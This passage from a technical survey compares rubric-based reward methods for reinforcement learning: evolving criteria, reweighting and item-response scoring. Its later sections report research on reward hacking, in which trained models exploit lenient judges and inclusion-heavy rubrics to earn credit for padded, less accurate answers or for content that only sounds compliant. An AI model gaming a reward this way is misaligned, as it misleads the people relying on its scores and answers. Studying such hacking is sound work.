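| DR Tulu | Every training step | New criteria join, and those that separate nothing leave | GPT-4.1 |
| EvoRubrics | Every training step | The whole rubric | A model trained alongside the policy |
| RACE | High, nearly equal rewards in many groups | The rubric writer, and so all later rubrics | The policy itself |
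| RARE | Full credit for all eight responses on a criterion | Up to three of the saturated criteria | GPT-5.4 |
| RuHarness | Each round of tasks | Criteria enter, pause or leave a pool | The agent's own model |

### Changing the rubric at every step

DR Tulu starts with a web search on each question. GPT-4.1 reads the results and writes an initial set of criteria, which stay in the rubric throughout training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's latest answers, the pages the policy found and the current criteria. It then writes new criteria that reward strengths the rubric doesn't yet cover or penalize bad habits.

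To limit the rubric's size, DR Tulu drops any added criterion on which every answer gets the same score. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the highest-ranked, up to a fixed number. This favors criteria that split the answers evenly. If scores are 0 or 1, a criterion that four of eight answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.50, while one that a single answer meets has 0.33. If there were room for only one of them, DR Tulu would drop the one that a single answer meets, even if that answer is the best of the eight.

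Without the evolving criteria, the agent's average on three benchmarks was up to two points lower, and the gap widened during training. A ceiling effect would produce this pattern, although new facts from the agent's searches could also explain it. The evolving criteria account for a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning, which raised the agent's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6 in the main experiment.

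DR Tulu doesn't depend heavily on a strong outside model. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the agent's own starting model, to write the rubrics and judge the responses, the average score rose by 4.4 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 points with the GPT models.

EvoRubrics also trains the rubric writer. The policy and the writer share one base model, and each has its own small set of added weights. At every step, the policy writes several answers to a question, the writer produces several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer on every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

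A rubric's reward is the average of four measures:

- the standard deviation of the scores it gives the answers;
- how much its criteria differ from each other in meaning;
- how closely it resembles an existing reference rubric;
- how much the policy's answers improve on the reference rubric when the policy revises them using the new one.

Only the first measure directly rewards criteria that separate responses. A writer trained on that measure alone could score well by writing criteria about trivial differences. The last two measures tie the writer to criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench. Ding and colleagues also tested a version without the physicians' criteria, in which the judge scores the revised answers on the new rubric instead.

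The table gives results for a four-billion-parameter policy as a percentage of the available points. The RaR-Medicine criteria come from language models, and no method trained on them.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 23.8 | 45.7 |
| Physicians' criteria, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 |
| EvoRubrics without the physicians' criteria | 34.0 | 41.7 |

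The version without the physicians' criteria kept most of the gain on HealthBench Hard but fell below the starting point on RaR-Medicine. The physicians' criteria therefore seem to matter most for learning that carries over to other medical questions, though Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

Some of the improvement over fixed criteria doesn't come from adapting the rubric. Ding and colleagues also tested a writer that produced new rubrics at each step but was never trained, and it still beat the fixed criteria. This version and the others with one or more of the writer's rewards removed scored between 29.1 and 34.5 on HealthBench Hard. Training the writer therefore added at least two points of the nearly nine-point gain, and averaging over several fresh rubrics added at least one.

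### Replacing only the saturated criteria

DR Tulu and EvoRubrics can discard criteria that still separate responses. RARE avoids this by replacing a criterion only when all eight scripts in a group get full credit on it. GPT-5.4 reads the scripts, the rubric and the judge's comments, then chooses up to three saturated criteria and writes replacements. Each replacement must address a difference that the remaining criteria don't cover, and it keeps the maximum score of the criterion it replaces.

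The judge applies the replacements to the same eight scripts, and GRPO uses the new rewards immediately. If $U$ is the set of replaced criteria, the reward for script $i$ is

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in U}s'_{ij}+\sum_{j\notin U}s_{ij}}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the script's score on criterion $j$, $s'_{ij}$ is its score on the replacement and $m_j$ is the maximum. Suppose a rubric has five criteria worth two points each, and two scripts both score 8 out of 10, with full credit on the criterion for including the elements the user asked for. The replacement for that criterion grades whether the plot explains its events. One script gets 2 and the other gets 0, so the rewards change from 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.6. The revised rubric stays in use when the same request comes up again.

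Tian and colleagues compared three kinds of replacement. The first gives full credit for a desired quality, such as a vivid setting. The second gives full credit when a flaw seen in the current scripts is absent, and less credit the worse the flaw is. The third mixes the two. The last column compares each method with a fixed rubric of the same type, either written for each request or shared within a type of video.

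| Training | Average score | Change from matching fixed rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.66 | |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 71.98 | |
| Fixed shared rubric | 72.81 | |
| RARE, checks for observed flaws | 75.80 | +3.82 |
| RARE, both kinds of check | 74.63 | +2.65 |
| RARE, checks for desired qualities | 73.96 | +1.98 |
| RARE, shared rubric revised five times | 73.89 | +1.08 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted | 70.37 | −1.61 |
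| Meta Policy Optimization, adapted | 71.61 | −1.20 |

The scores are averages over four training runs. Checks for observed flaws performed best on all three types of video. However, compared with the shared fixed rubric, which was the stronger of the two fixed rubrics, the best version of RARE gained 2.99 points and the version that rewards desired qualities gained only 1.15.

Flaws may make better criteria than desired qualities because at least one current script already shows the flaw. If the judge agrees, that script loses points and the tie breaks. A desired quality, by contrast, may be present in every script or in none. Replacement criteria aimed at flaws created a difference between scripts in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for those aimed at qualities. The flaw criteria were also less likely to saturate again when the request came up again (24.5% against 34.1%).

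When the mixed version wrote both kinds of check for the same eight scripts, scores on the flaw checks had 19% more variance than scores on the other kind. This comparison is fairer because the request, the scripts and the judge were identical.

The success of flaw checks seems to conflict with RubricHub, where leaving out penalties for errors improved training, but RubricHub and RARE use flaws differently. For RubricHub, Li and colleagues had a model list possible errors in advance and subtracted points for them. They blamed the worse results with penalties on a judge that often misapplied negative criteria. RARE describes flaws that have just appeared and defines every score level, which may make the judge's task easier.

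GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and graded the final scripts, so the scores may be biased toward its own standards. Two other tests make it less likely that this bias explains the whole gain. Claude Sonnet 5, comparing scripts with the method hidden, also preferred RARE's in every video type. Five computer science doctoral students compared 60 pairs, and the majority preferred RARE in 38 and the fixed rubric in 13, with no winner in the other nine. The students weren't professional scriptwriters, but they agreed with each other fairly well.

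RARE's additional cost was modest. Training with flaw checks required 7.8% more calls to the judge and rubric writer than training with fixed rubrics.

The two adapted rivals did worse than an unchanged rubric, which suggests that changing criteria can do harm. But Tian and colleagues did the adapting themselves, and script writing is very different from the task DR Tulu was built for. Their version of DR Tulu wrote new criteria from the scripts alone, without searches. Each request also came up only twice, so criteria saved from the first pass could be reused just once. The other rival, Meta Policy Optimization, periodically rewrites a rubric shared by all requests. The results don't show that either original method fails in the settings where its developers used it.

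### Losing requirements that leave the rubric

A policy may stop meeting a requirement once the rubric no longer rewards it. Suppose eight answers about the red foot all list warning signs, and RARE replaces the criterion for listing them with one for explaining the cause. A later answer could then omit the warning signs without losing points.

Tian and colleagues checked for this with the same 940 replacement cases in which some saturated criteria later began to separate scripts again. The judge scored the newly written scripts on both the old and new criteria. The table shows how often at least one of eight scripts received less than full credit.

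| Scripts | Old criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Written just before the replacement | 0% | 73% |
| Written after the first pass through the requests | 44% | 53% |
| Written at the end of training | 34% | 43% |

The share of individual scripts that fully met the old criteria rose from 86.6% after the first pass to 90.4% at the end, even though those criteria were no longer in the rubric. This is evidence against widespread forgetting. But the experiment did not include a policy trained with the old criteria still in the rubric, which might have improved more. A failure rate near 10% could also be serious if the unmet criterion concerned safety.

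The table also suggests the replacements are less powerful than they first appeared. On newly written scripts, the new criteria revealed a shortfall only about ten percentage points more often than the old ones. The old criteria start at a 0% shortfall rate because RARE replaces criteria that all eight scripts have just met. A criterion with a true pass rate of 0.9 would qualify for replacement 43% of the time, so RARE probably replaces many criteria that the policy has not yet mastered.

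Keeping the old criterion beside the new one would avoid the problem. When every script gets full credit on the old criterion, it adds the same amount to every score and leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so keeping it would produce the same update for the current group as deleting it. The old criterion would also penalize a later script that failed it. The drawbacks are a longer rubric, more judging and more chances for the judge to fail a good response by mistake. RubricHub keeps its old criteria, and DR Tulu protects its initial ones. Tian and colleagues did not test a version of RARE that adds criteria instead of replacing them.

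As a compromise, RuHarness lets a criterion leave the active list and come back. It improves an agent's harness (the instructions, tools, memory and control code around the language model) without changing the model's weights. After each round of tasks, the model looks for failures that recur across tasks and turns them into criteria. A judge that isn't told whether the agent succeeded then marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable for each run.

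A new criterion must first pass a check. RuHarness rejects it if it rarely applies, finds no violations in failed runs, or finds them just as often in successful ones. After that, a criterion can be in one of four states:

1. On probation, while RuHarness gathers evidence that it is useful.
2. Active, when it can guide changes to the harness.
3. Dormant, when the failure it describes has stopped occurring.
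4. Retired, when it has been uninformative for a long time.

A dormant criterion becomes active again if the failure returns. In the red foot example, the criterion about warning signs could go dormant once every answer included them, then become active again if a later answer left them out. The judge would have to check dormant criteria occasionally to catch this.

RuHarness ranks the active criteria after every round and uses the top ten. With the weights that Chen, Yan and colleagues chose, the usefulness of a criterion is

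$$U=D+P+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(C+N-R\right)$$

$D$ measures how well the criterion separates successful runs from failed ones, and $P$ measures how well a violation predicts failure. $C$ is the share of current failures that the criterion covers, $N$ reflects failures that no other criterion has found, and $R$ is the criterion's overlap with other criteria. The method ranks criteria by a cautious estimate of $U$, the 20th percentile of its plausible values, to avoid relying on a criterion that looks good after only a few runs.

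Chen, Yan and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of task, including software engineering and mathematics. These are the average success rates on tasks that the agent had not seen during improvement:

| Criteria guiding the changes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No changes to the harness | 44.2% |
| Initial criteria, kept fixed | 44.4% |
| No criteria | 45.8% |
| All current criteria | 49.0% |
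| Ten most useful current criteria | 53.7% |

Fixed criteria did slightly worse on average than no criteria, which Chen, Yan and colleagues attribute to outdated criteria drawing attention to problems already solved. But fixed criteria did better than none in three of the five kinds of task, and large losses in the other two, office work and coding, pulled the average down. The evidence that outdated criteria are harmful is therefore weak. The benefit of updating the criteria is much clearer, since the full method beat fixed criteria in all five kinds of task.

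These results don't show how much the dormant state contributes, because no version of the experiment removed it. RuHarness also uses the success or failure of each task to identify useful criteria. Open-ended writing has no such outcome to check, so a similar system for rubric rewards would need human comparisons or another outside measure of quality.

### Training on an order the old rubric barely supports

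RACE trains the rubric writer only when its rubrics seem to have stopped separating responses. During policy training, it counts a group of responses as saturated if their average reward is high and the standard deviation of their rewards is at most 0.06. When a running average of the share of saturated groups reaches a threshold, initially 40%, RACE pauses policy training and trains the rubric writer. It switches back when the writer's average reward over the last five steps is no more than 0.005 above its average over the previous five.

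Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second. Chen, Jiang and colleagues suggest that rewards saturated sooner as the policy improved. However, RACE also adjusts its thresholds to bring policy phases close to 25 steps, making the next switch easier after a phase that runs too long. Part of the decrease may come from this adjustment.

To train the writer, RACE uses groups in which varied responses got nearly equal rewards. It stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response from each, treating the first as better. The writer then produces eight new rubrics for the question, and the judge scores both responses on each. If $m$ is the first response's lead on the new rubric and $m_{\text{old}}$ is its lead on the old one, the writer's reward is

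$$\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

The clip function limits the reward to between −1 and 1. Suppose the old rubric gave the two responses 0.92 and 0.90. A new rubric that gives them 0.90 and 0.60 receives the maximum reward of 1, and one that gives them 0.60 and 0.90 receives −1.

In the paper's main text, the formula for choosing the better response uses arg min, which selects the response with the lowest score. It should use arg max, as the algorithm in the appendix does.

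Even with the correct formula, the method relies on a rubric to identify the better response right after finding that the rubric can't separate the two. If the 0.02 lead in the example was a judging error, the writer gets full marks for a rubric that favors the worse response by a wide margin. Random errors partly cancel out over many pairs and mainly slow learning, but a consistent bias is more dangerous. If the judge slightly prefers longer answers, the writer can learn to produce rubrics that strongly favor them.

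Chen, Jiang and colleagues report that the old scores were less than 0.025 apart in only 5.2% of stored pairs. This is limited evidence that the scores separated better responses from worse ones, because the method picks the highest and lowest of eight scores. If all eight responses were equally good and judging errors had a standard deviation of 0.03, those two scores would still be about 0.09 apart on average.

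The 5.2% figure is also surprisingly low. About a quarter of all groups had equal rewards, and the method stores a pair from each of these groups unless the responses are almost identical, so ties should make up a large share of the stored pairs. In tied pairs, a fixed rule decides which response counts as better. The figure may be low because it comes from a subset of the training data.

The results suggest that the stored order was right more often than wrong. On RewardBench 2, RACE's rubrics were 49.2% accurate. Rubrics from EvoLM, which alternates between training the policy and the rubric writer every 50 steps, reached 46.0%, and those from the same base model without training reached 26.2%. Part of the improvement over the untrained model may come from better formatting, since many early rubrics were unreadable. When RACE trained on random pairs instead of those the old rubric had failed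 to separate, accuracy was 47.9%, so the difficult pairs helped slightly.

The trained policies averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, against 71.3 for EvoLM. The switching rule seems to matter, because replacing it with fixed phases of 50 steps lowered the average to 71.3 and accuracy on RewardBench 2 to 44.3%. The advantage over EvoLM also nearly disappeared when the target phases were 10 and 5 steps instead of 25 and 12, which gave an average of 71.4. As in the tests of EvoLM, most of the benchmarks have checkable answers.

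A developer could reduce the risk by checking the ranking of each stored pair before training on it. A stronger judge could compare the two responses side by side, once in each order, without access to the old scores. The developer would discard pairs where the judge's preference changed with the order. The remaining pairs would give the writer a ranking that doesn't depend on the rubric being replaced.

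## Reweighting the criteria already in the rubric

To write better criteria, a model has to find a difference between responses and judge which side is better. Reweighting skips both steps and changes how the judge's existing verdicts add up, so two responses that meet different criteria can get different scores even if their totals were equal before. Shen and colleagues use whitened weights to avoid counting overlapping criteria twice. Other methods set the weights according to how the current group of responses performed.

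### Three ways to set the weights

Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, introduced DIVA, short for discriminative variance weighting. It weights each criterion by the variance of its scores across the group. For yes-or-no verdicts with pass rate $p_i$, the variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the reward for response $g$ is

$$r_g=\frac{\sum_i\left[p_i(1-p_i)+\epsilon\right]c_{ig}}{\sum_i\left[p_i(1-p_i)+\epsilon\right]}$$

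where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The points that the rubric's writers assigned play no part.

POW3R, from Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, keeps those points and multiplies them by a factor. The factor compares the standard deviation of a criterion's verdicts, $s_i$, with the weighted average for its category, $\bar s$:

$$\alpha_i=\operatorname{clip}\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\frac{s_i}{\bar s},\;0.67,\;1.5\right)$$

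Each category, such as accuracy or style, keeps the same share of the total. The factors start at 1 and move a fifth of the way toward this target after each pass through the training prompts.

A third rule comes from *CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents on tasks spanning several services, such as email and calendars. It gives criterion $i$ a weight of $0.01+(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the fraction of responses that meet the criterion, so criteria that are met less often count more.

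The table shows all three applied to four made-up answers about the red foot. The criteria have equal points and belong to one category. The POW3R column shows where its weights would settle if the verdicts stayed the same.

| Criterion | C | D | E | F | Pass rate | DIVA weight | POW3R weight | CompoWorld weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives correct information | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 13% | 0% |
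| Is concise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| Lists warning signs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 40% | 26% | 20% |
| Explains the role of the calf muscles | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| Says how long the redness should last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0% | 13% | 40% |

| Scoring | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| DIVA | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
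| POW3R | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| CompoWorld | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, D ties with E and C ties with F. All three methods break both ties, but they order D and E differently. DIVA and POW3R rank E higher because the criterion about warning signs splits the group evenly. CompoWorld ranks D higher because only one answer explains the role of the calf muscles. Both reasons are unrelated to which answer would help the patient more.

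DIVA gives a criterion the most weight when its pass rate is one half, while CompoWorld does so when the pass rate is zero, where the paper acknowledges that the criterion doesn't separate responses at all. A criterion's effect on the spread of rewards is its weight times the standard deviation of its verdicts, and under CompoWorld's rule that product is largest at a pass rate of about one quarter.

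Saturated criteria don't affect GRPO's advantages, so reducing their weight doesn't change the advantages by itself. Only the relative weights of the criteria that distinguish between responses in the group matter. In the table, those weights are 30:40:30 for DIVA and 24:26:24 for POW3R, so POW3R's adjustment is mild. It can have a larger effect across categories, because a category full of saturated criteria otherwise has little influence on the reward.

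### How the weights performed in training

Before training anything, Tyagi and colleagues sampled two models' responses to 1,300 prompts. They found that between 45% and 51% of the rubric weight within categories was on criteria that every response met or every response failed, so those criteria could not separate the responses. The points people had assigned were almost uncorrelated with the variance of the verdicts, so important criteria were no more likely than minor ones to separate responses.

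They then trained three small models on questions about images and three on HealthBench, with three runs per setting. They scored every model with the original weights, so POW3R couldn't score higher just by changing the scale. The table shows the results averaged over the models.

| Reward used in training | Image questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2 | 26.7 |
| Original points | 44.1 | 28.3 |
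| Original points, equal weight for each category | 45.0 | 29.4 |
| POW3R | 46.1 | 30.8 |

Nearly half of POW3R's advantage over the original points comes from balancing the categories, which doesn't depend on the responses at all.

The rest is harder to attribute to reweighting. Because the factors start at 1, POW3R's reward is the same as the category-balanced one until a prompt comes up a second time. Yet on one of the image models, POW3R was more than a point ahead at the first checkpoint, after 83 steps. Going by the reported batch settings, training had covered at most a third of the prompts by then. The final lead for that model was 0.9 points, so chance may account for much of it. The paper's claim that POW3R learns 2.5 to 4 times faster is based on the same checkpoints and compares POW3R with the slower of the two alternatives each time.

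For DIVA, Cook and colleagues report an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, using Qwen3-8B.

CompoWorld reweighted its criteria in response to something like a ceiling effect. After the agent had learned to imitate successful runs, it met most of the easy criteria and its average reward was high, but it still often failed to complete whole tasks. In a comparison of two training runs, the reweighted one started behind (about 0.63 against 0.68), overtook the other around step 50 and led by 0.76 to 0.67 at step 140. On eight outside benchmarks, reinforcement learning with the new weights added only 1.2 points on average, and scores on one fell.

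### Inferring quality from the whole pattern

In September 2026, Yazdani and colleagues introduced Rubric Response Theory, which replaces the weighted sum. It estimates the level of quality that would best explain all of a response's verdicts together, and uses that estimate as the reward.

The method builds on item response theory. A small network reads the prompt and each criterion and predicts the criterion's difficulty $b_i$ and discrimination $a_i$. These give $P_i(\theta)$, the chance that a response of quality $\theta$ meets the criterion. The reward is the quality that maximizes

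$$\sum_i\left[c_i\log P_i(\theta)+(1-c_i)\log\left(1-P_i(\theta)\right)\right]-\frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

The sum measures how well a given quality explains the verdicts, and the last term pulls the estimate toward an average of zero. After each training step, the network adjusts its predictions to fit the latest verdicts, so a criterion can become easier as the policy improves.

Whether this breaks ties depends on the shape of $P_i(\theta)$. With the logistic curve, setting the slope of the expression to zero gives

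$$\sum_i a_i c_i=\sum_i a_i P_i(\theta)+\theta$$

The right side is the same function for every response and rises with $\theta$. A response's rank therefore depends only on the left side, which is the total of the criteria it met, weighted by discrimination. If all criteria discriminate equally, only the number of criteria met matters, so two responses that meet the same number tie even if one met harder criteria.

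Yazdani and colleagues use the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic curve. The two look almost the same, but the normal curve approaches 0 and 1 faster, which makes unexpected verdicts stronger evidence. With a discrimination of 1, the verdict on a criterion has a coefficient of about 1.6 when the response's quality equals the criterion's difficulty, and about 2.4 when they differ by two units. With the logistic curve, the coefficient is 1 at any distance.

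Suppose a rubric has two criteria with a discrimination of 1, and each of two responses meets one of them. The inferred qualities are:

| Difficulties of the two criteria | Logistic curve, either response | Normal curve, meets only the easier | Normal curve, meets only the harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| −2 and 0 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.62 |

In the first row, a response ranks higher because it unexpectedly met the hard criterion, while in the second row, a response ranks lower because it unexpectedly failed a very easy one. Most criteria are easy for strong responses, so comparisons between them usually resemble the second row. When strong responses have equal totals, using the normal curve therefore tends to penalize the one that failed an easy criterion.

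To test the two curves, Yazdani and colleagues gave every criterion the same discrimination and compared pairs of real responses that met the same number of criteria. The normal curve separated 83.3% of these pairs on medical questions and 39.3% on science questions, while the logistic curve separated none. The pairs that stayed tied under the normal curve had probably met exactly the same criteria.

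### Rubric Response Theory as a reward

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics with each kind of reward. These are average percentages of the available points:

| Reward used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 70.0 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| Original points (ordinary GRPO) | 73.8 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |
| Rubric Response Theory, network fixed | 75.2 |
| Rubric Response Theory, network updated | 75.5 |

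The full method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO. The gain was larger, 2.8 to 5.6 points, on medical and science criteria that the untrained model usually failed. DIVA did worse than ordinary GRPO, perhaps because this test counts the points that DIVA ignores.

Breaking ties doesn't seem to explain the gain. Two other versions used the same normal curve but took each criterion's difficulty from its pass rate and gave all criteria equal discrimination. They scored 73.8 and 73.9, no better than the original points. Scores improved only when the network estimated difficulty and discrimination from the text.

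It may also be partly luck, because each condition had a single training run. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between runs. With two other models, the method's average share of criteria met was 0.2 points below ordinary GRPO's for one and 0.1 points above it for the other. More consistently, the method produced shorter responses than ordinary GRPO in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

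The same estimates can reduce the amount of judging needed. At each step, the method picks the criterion with the most Fisher information about the responses' current estimated qualities, has the judge apply it to the whole group, and updates the estimates. With half of the criteria judged, the average score was 73.9, about the same as ordinary GRPO with all of them. Ordinary GRPO with a random half scored 71.4. On medical and science questions, judging half of the criteria cut judge requests by 49% and the time per training step by about a quarter. It also eliminated nearly all of the method's advantage over ordinary GRPO, since the matching version with full judging scored 75.2.

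### Ties that no weights can break

All of these methods calculate a response's reward from its own verdicts and from numbers shared by the whole group, so two responses with identical verdicts always get identical rewards. Answers A and B still tie on the five generic criteria, even under Rubric Response Theory. Only a new criterion, or some other source of information about quality, can separate them.

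Many ties are already of this kind. In groups of eight, Rubric Response Theory reduced the share of tied pairs from 5.8% to 3.6% on medical questions, but only from 20.6% to 19.1% on science questions. The problem should grow during training as more criteria saturate, which Tian and colleagues observed with video scripts. Reweighting can delay the need for new criteria, but it can't separate responses that all meet every criterion.

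### When a rarely failed requirement loses weight

A criterion's variance measures how much it separates the current responses, not how much it matters. Suppose a rubric gives ten points for recommending nothing harmful and one point for being concise. Of sixteen answers, fifteen are safe and eight are concise, and the one harmful answer is among the concise ones. The table shows the advantage GRPO would assign. The Rubric Response Theory values assume equal discrimination and difficulties that match the pass rates.

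| Method | Harmful but concise answer | Safe but wordy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original points | −3.8 | +0.1 |
| POW3R, one category | −3.7 | −0.1 |
| Rubric Response Theory | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| DIVA | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| CompoWorld | +0.7 | −1.0 |

DIVA and CompoWorld would train the policy toward the harmful answer and away from eight safe ones. The safety criterion would regain weight if more answers failed it, but only after the policy had become less safe. CompoWorld's rule makes more sense for its own tasks, where success requires meeting every condition and no condition is weighted above the others. Rubric Response Theory does rank the harmful answer last, but it treats harm as only slightly worse than wordiness.

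POW3R comes close to the original result because it limits how much its factors can differ. No factor can be more than 1.5/0.67, or about 2.2, times another, so a ten-point criterion always counts at least four times as much as a one-point criterion in the same category.

Variance can also come from the judge. If a judge gives random verdicts on an unclear criterion, the criterion's pass rate drifts toward one half, where DIVA assigns the most weight. Yazdani and colleagues tested this by corrupting verdicts on 30% of the criteria and measuring how closely each method's advantages matched those from a simple count of the clean verdicts. On medical questions at the middle noise level, the similarity was 50% for a simple count of the corrupted verdicts, 44% for POW3R and 39% for DIVA. A version of Rubric Response Theory fitted to each rubric reached 56%, but it did slightly worse than counting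 when the errors were spread over all criteria. *RAR^2* (2026) addresses the problem by separating stable differences between responses from inconsistent judging of the same response.

Other methods make sure that rare failures still affect the score. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) standardizes each criterion's scores separately and then applies fixed weights, so a single failure among eight responses counts as −2.65 on that criterion before weighting. Standardizing would also magnify a mistaken verdict, so the method uses only criteria that have passed a reliability check. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has the judge raise the weights of criteria about what an answer must avoid. The judge may give a ban on unsafe advice several times the highest weight in the rubric, and may not lower any of these criteria below its original weight.

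Judging only part of the rubric creates a further risk for safety criteria. A requirement that almost every response meets provides little Fisher information, so a method that picks the most informative half of the criteria would often skip it, and the judge would then miss the rare response that fails it. A developer could avoid this by having the judge check the safety criteria every time and selecting only among the rest.

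## When a criterion separates responses but not by quality

Any feature that one response has and another lacks will separate them. Answer A about the red foot has 56 words and answer B has 94, so the criterion "The response has more than 75 words" would break their tie just as well as the one about warning signs. It would even rank B first, but a padded version of A would pass it too.

Pass rates, tie rates and the spread of scores measure only how much a criterion separates responses, so they can't tell a good criterion from an arbitrary one. A good criterion also has to favor the better response, get the same verdict from different judges, matter to the task and add information that the other criteria lack. These made-up criteria for the patient's question could all separate responses:

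| Criterion | Problem |
|---|---|
| Says that the redness is nothing to worry about | It favors overconfident answers |
| Strikes the right emotional note | Judges would often disagree |
| Has more than 75 words | Length in itself doesn't help the patient |
| Says when to go to an emergency room | It mostly repeats the criterion about warning signs |

A criterion drawn from a strong response can easily reward a quirk of that response. Besides listing the warning signs, answer B mentions that the calf muscles have weakened. A model asked what distinguishes B from A could write "The response explains the role of the calf muscles." That criterion ranks this pair correctly, but if the sentence with the warning signs moves from B to A, A becomes the safer answer and the criterion still favors B. A single pair can't show which of several differences made one response better, and more pairs won't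 help much if the strong responses all come from one model that tends to explain mechanisms.

Several such criteria can together outweigh the one that matters. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer is "Canberra" and a rubric with one criterion for correctness and two for style. The correct answer fails both style criteria and scores 1/3, while a wrong answer that meets both scores 2/3. Unnecessary criteria may also help explain why GPT-4o judged JudgeBench pairs less accurately with a rubric written from the prompt alone than with no rubric.

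### Rewarding what a response includes

Training on a flawed rubric can teach a policy to exploit the flaw. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. The judge may credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric leaves out something important.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with RubricHub criteria. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses. At checkpoints 25 steps apart, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

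| Subject | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Measured against medical experts, the strong training judge was about as accurate as the panel members, so some of its apparent errors may be the panel's. There is better evidence of a problem with the weak judge. On HealthBench, the model trained with it peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the model trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316.

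To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge and the same model before training. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of 500 prompts. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. These are the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
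|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training clearly made the answers longer and more complete, but the evidence that it made them worse overall is weaker. The instructions for these ratings bias the comparison somewhat, because they required the panel to score a response that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. No people compared the responses. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.212 to 0.308.

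The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by whether they reward a response for containing something or for avoiding a fault.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains something | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Avoids a fault | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer lists of fine criteria may increase length further, because each new criterion usually rewards one more item. An answer that fails the criterion for concision loses 0.20 when there are five equally weighted criteria, but only 0.05 when there are twenty. If the other nineteen all reward including something, adding a page that covers three more items raises the score by a net 0.10, even if the answer then fails on concision.

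This part of the study is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on rubrics with a different balance or length, so they can't say that the balance caused the ratings to decline. When the model met more of the "contains something" criteria on a prompt, its answers tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims.

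Finer criteria can also reduce errors by the judge. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. Splitting such a criterion would prevent that mistake. Criteria based on observed flaws, like those in RARE, could give more weight to avoiding flaws.

### Credit for content that isn't there

Even a well-chosen criterion fails if the judge credits responses that merely sound as if they meet it. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this vacuous credit in *MetaRubric*. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often they need checkups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit anyway.

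An experiment measured this problem using 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 edited each response in two ways. One edit removed everything needed to meet the criterion and kept the generic statements, and the other did the reverse. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit after each edit.

| Training judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
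|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the required content made GPT-4o-mini withdraw credit only 11 percentage points more often than removing filler did.

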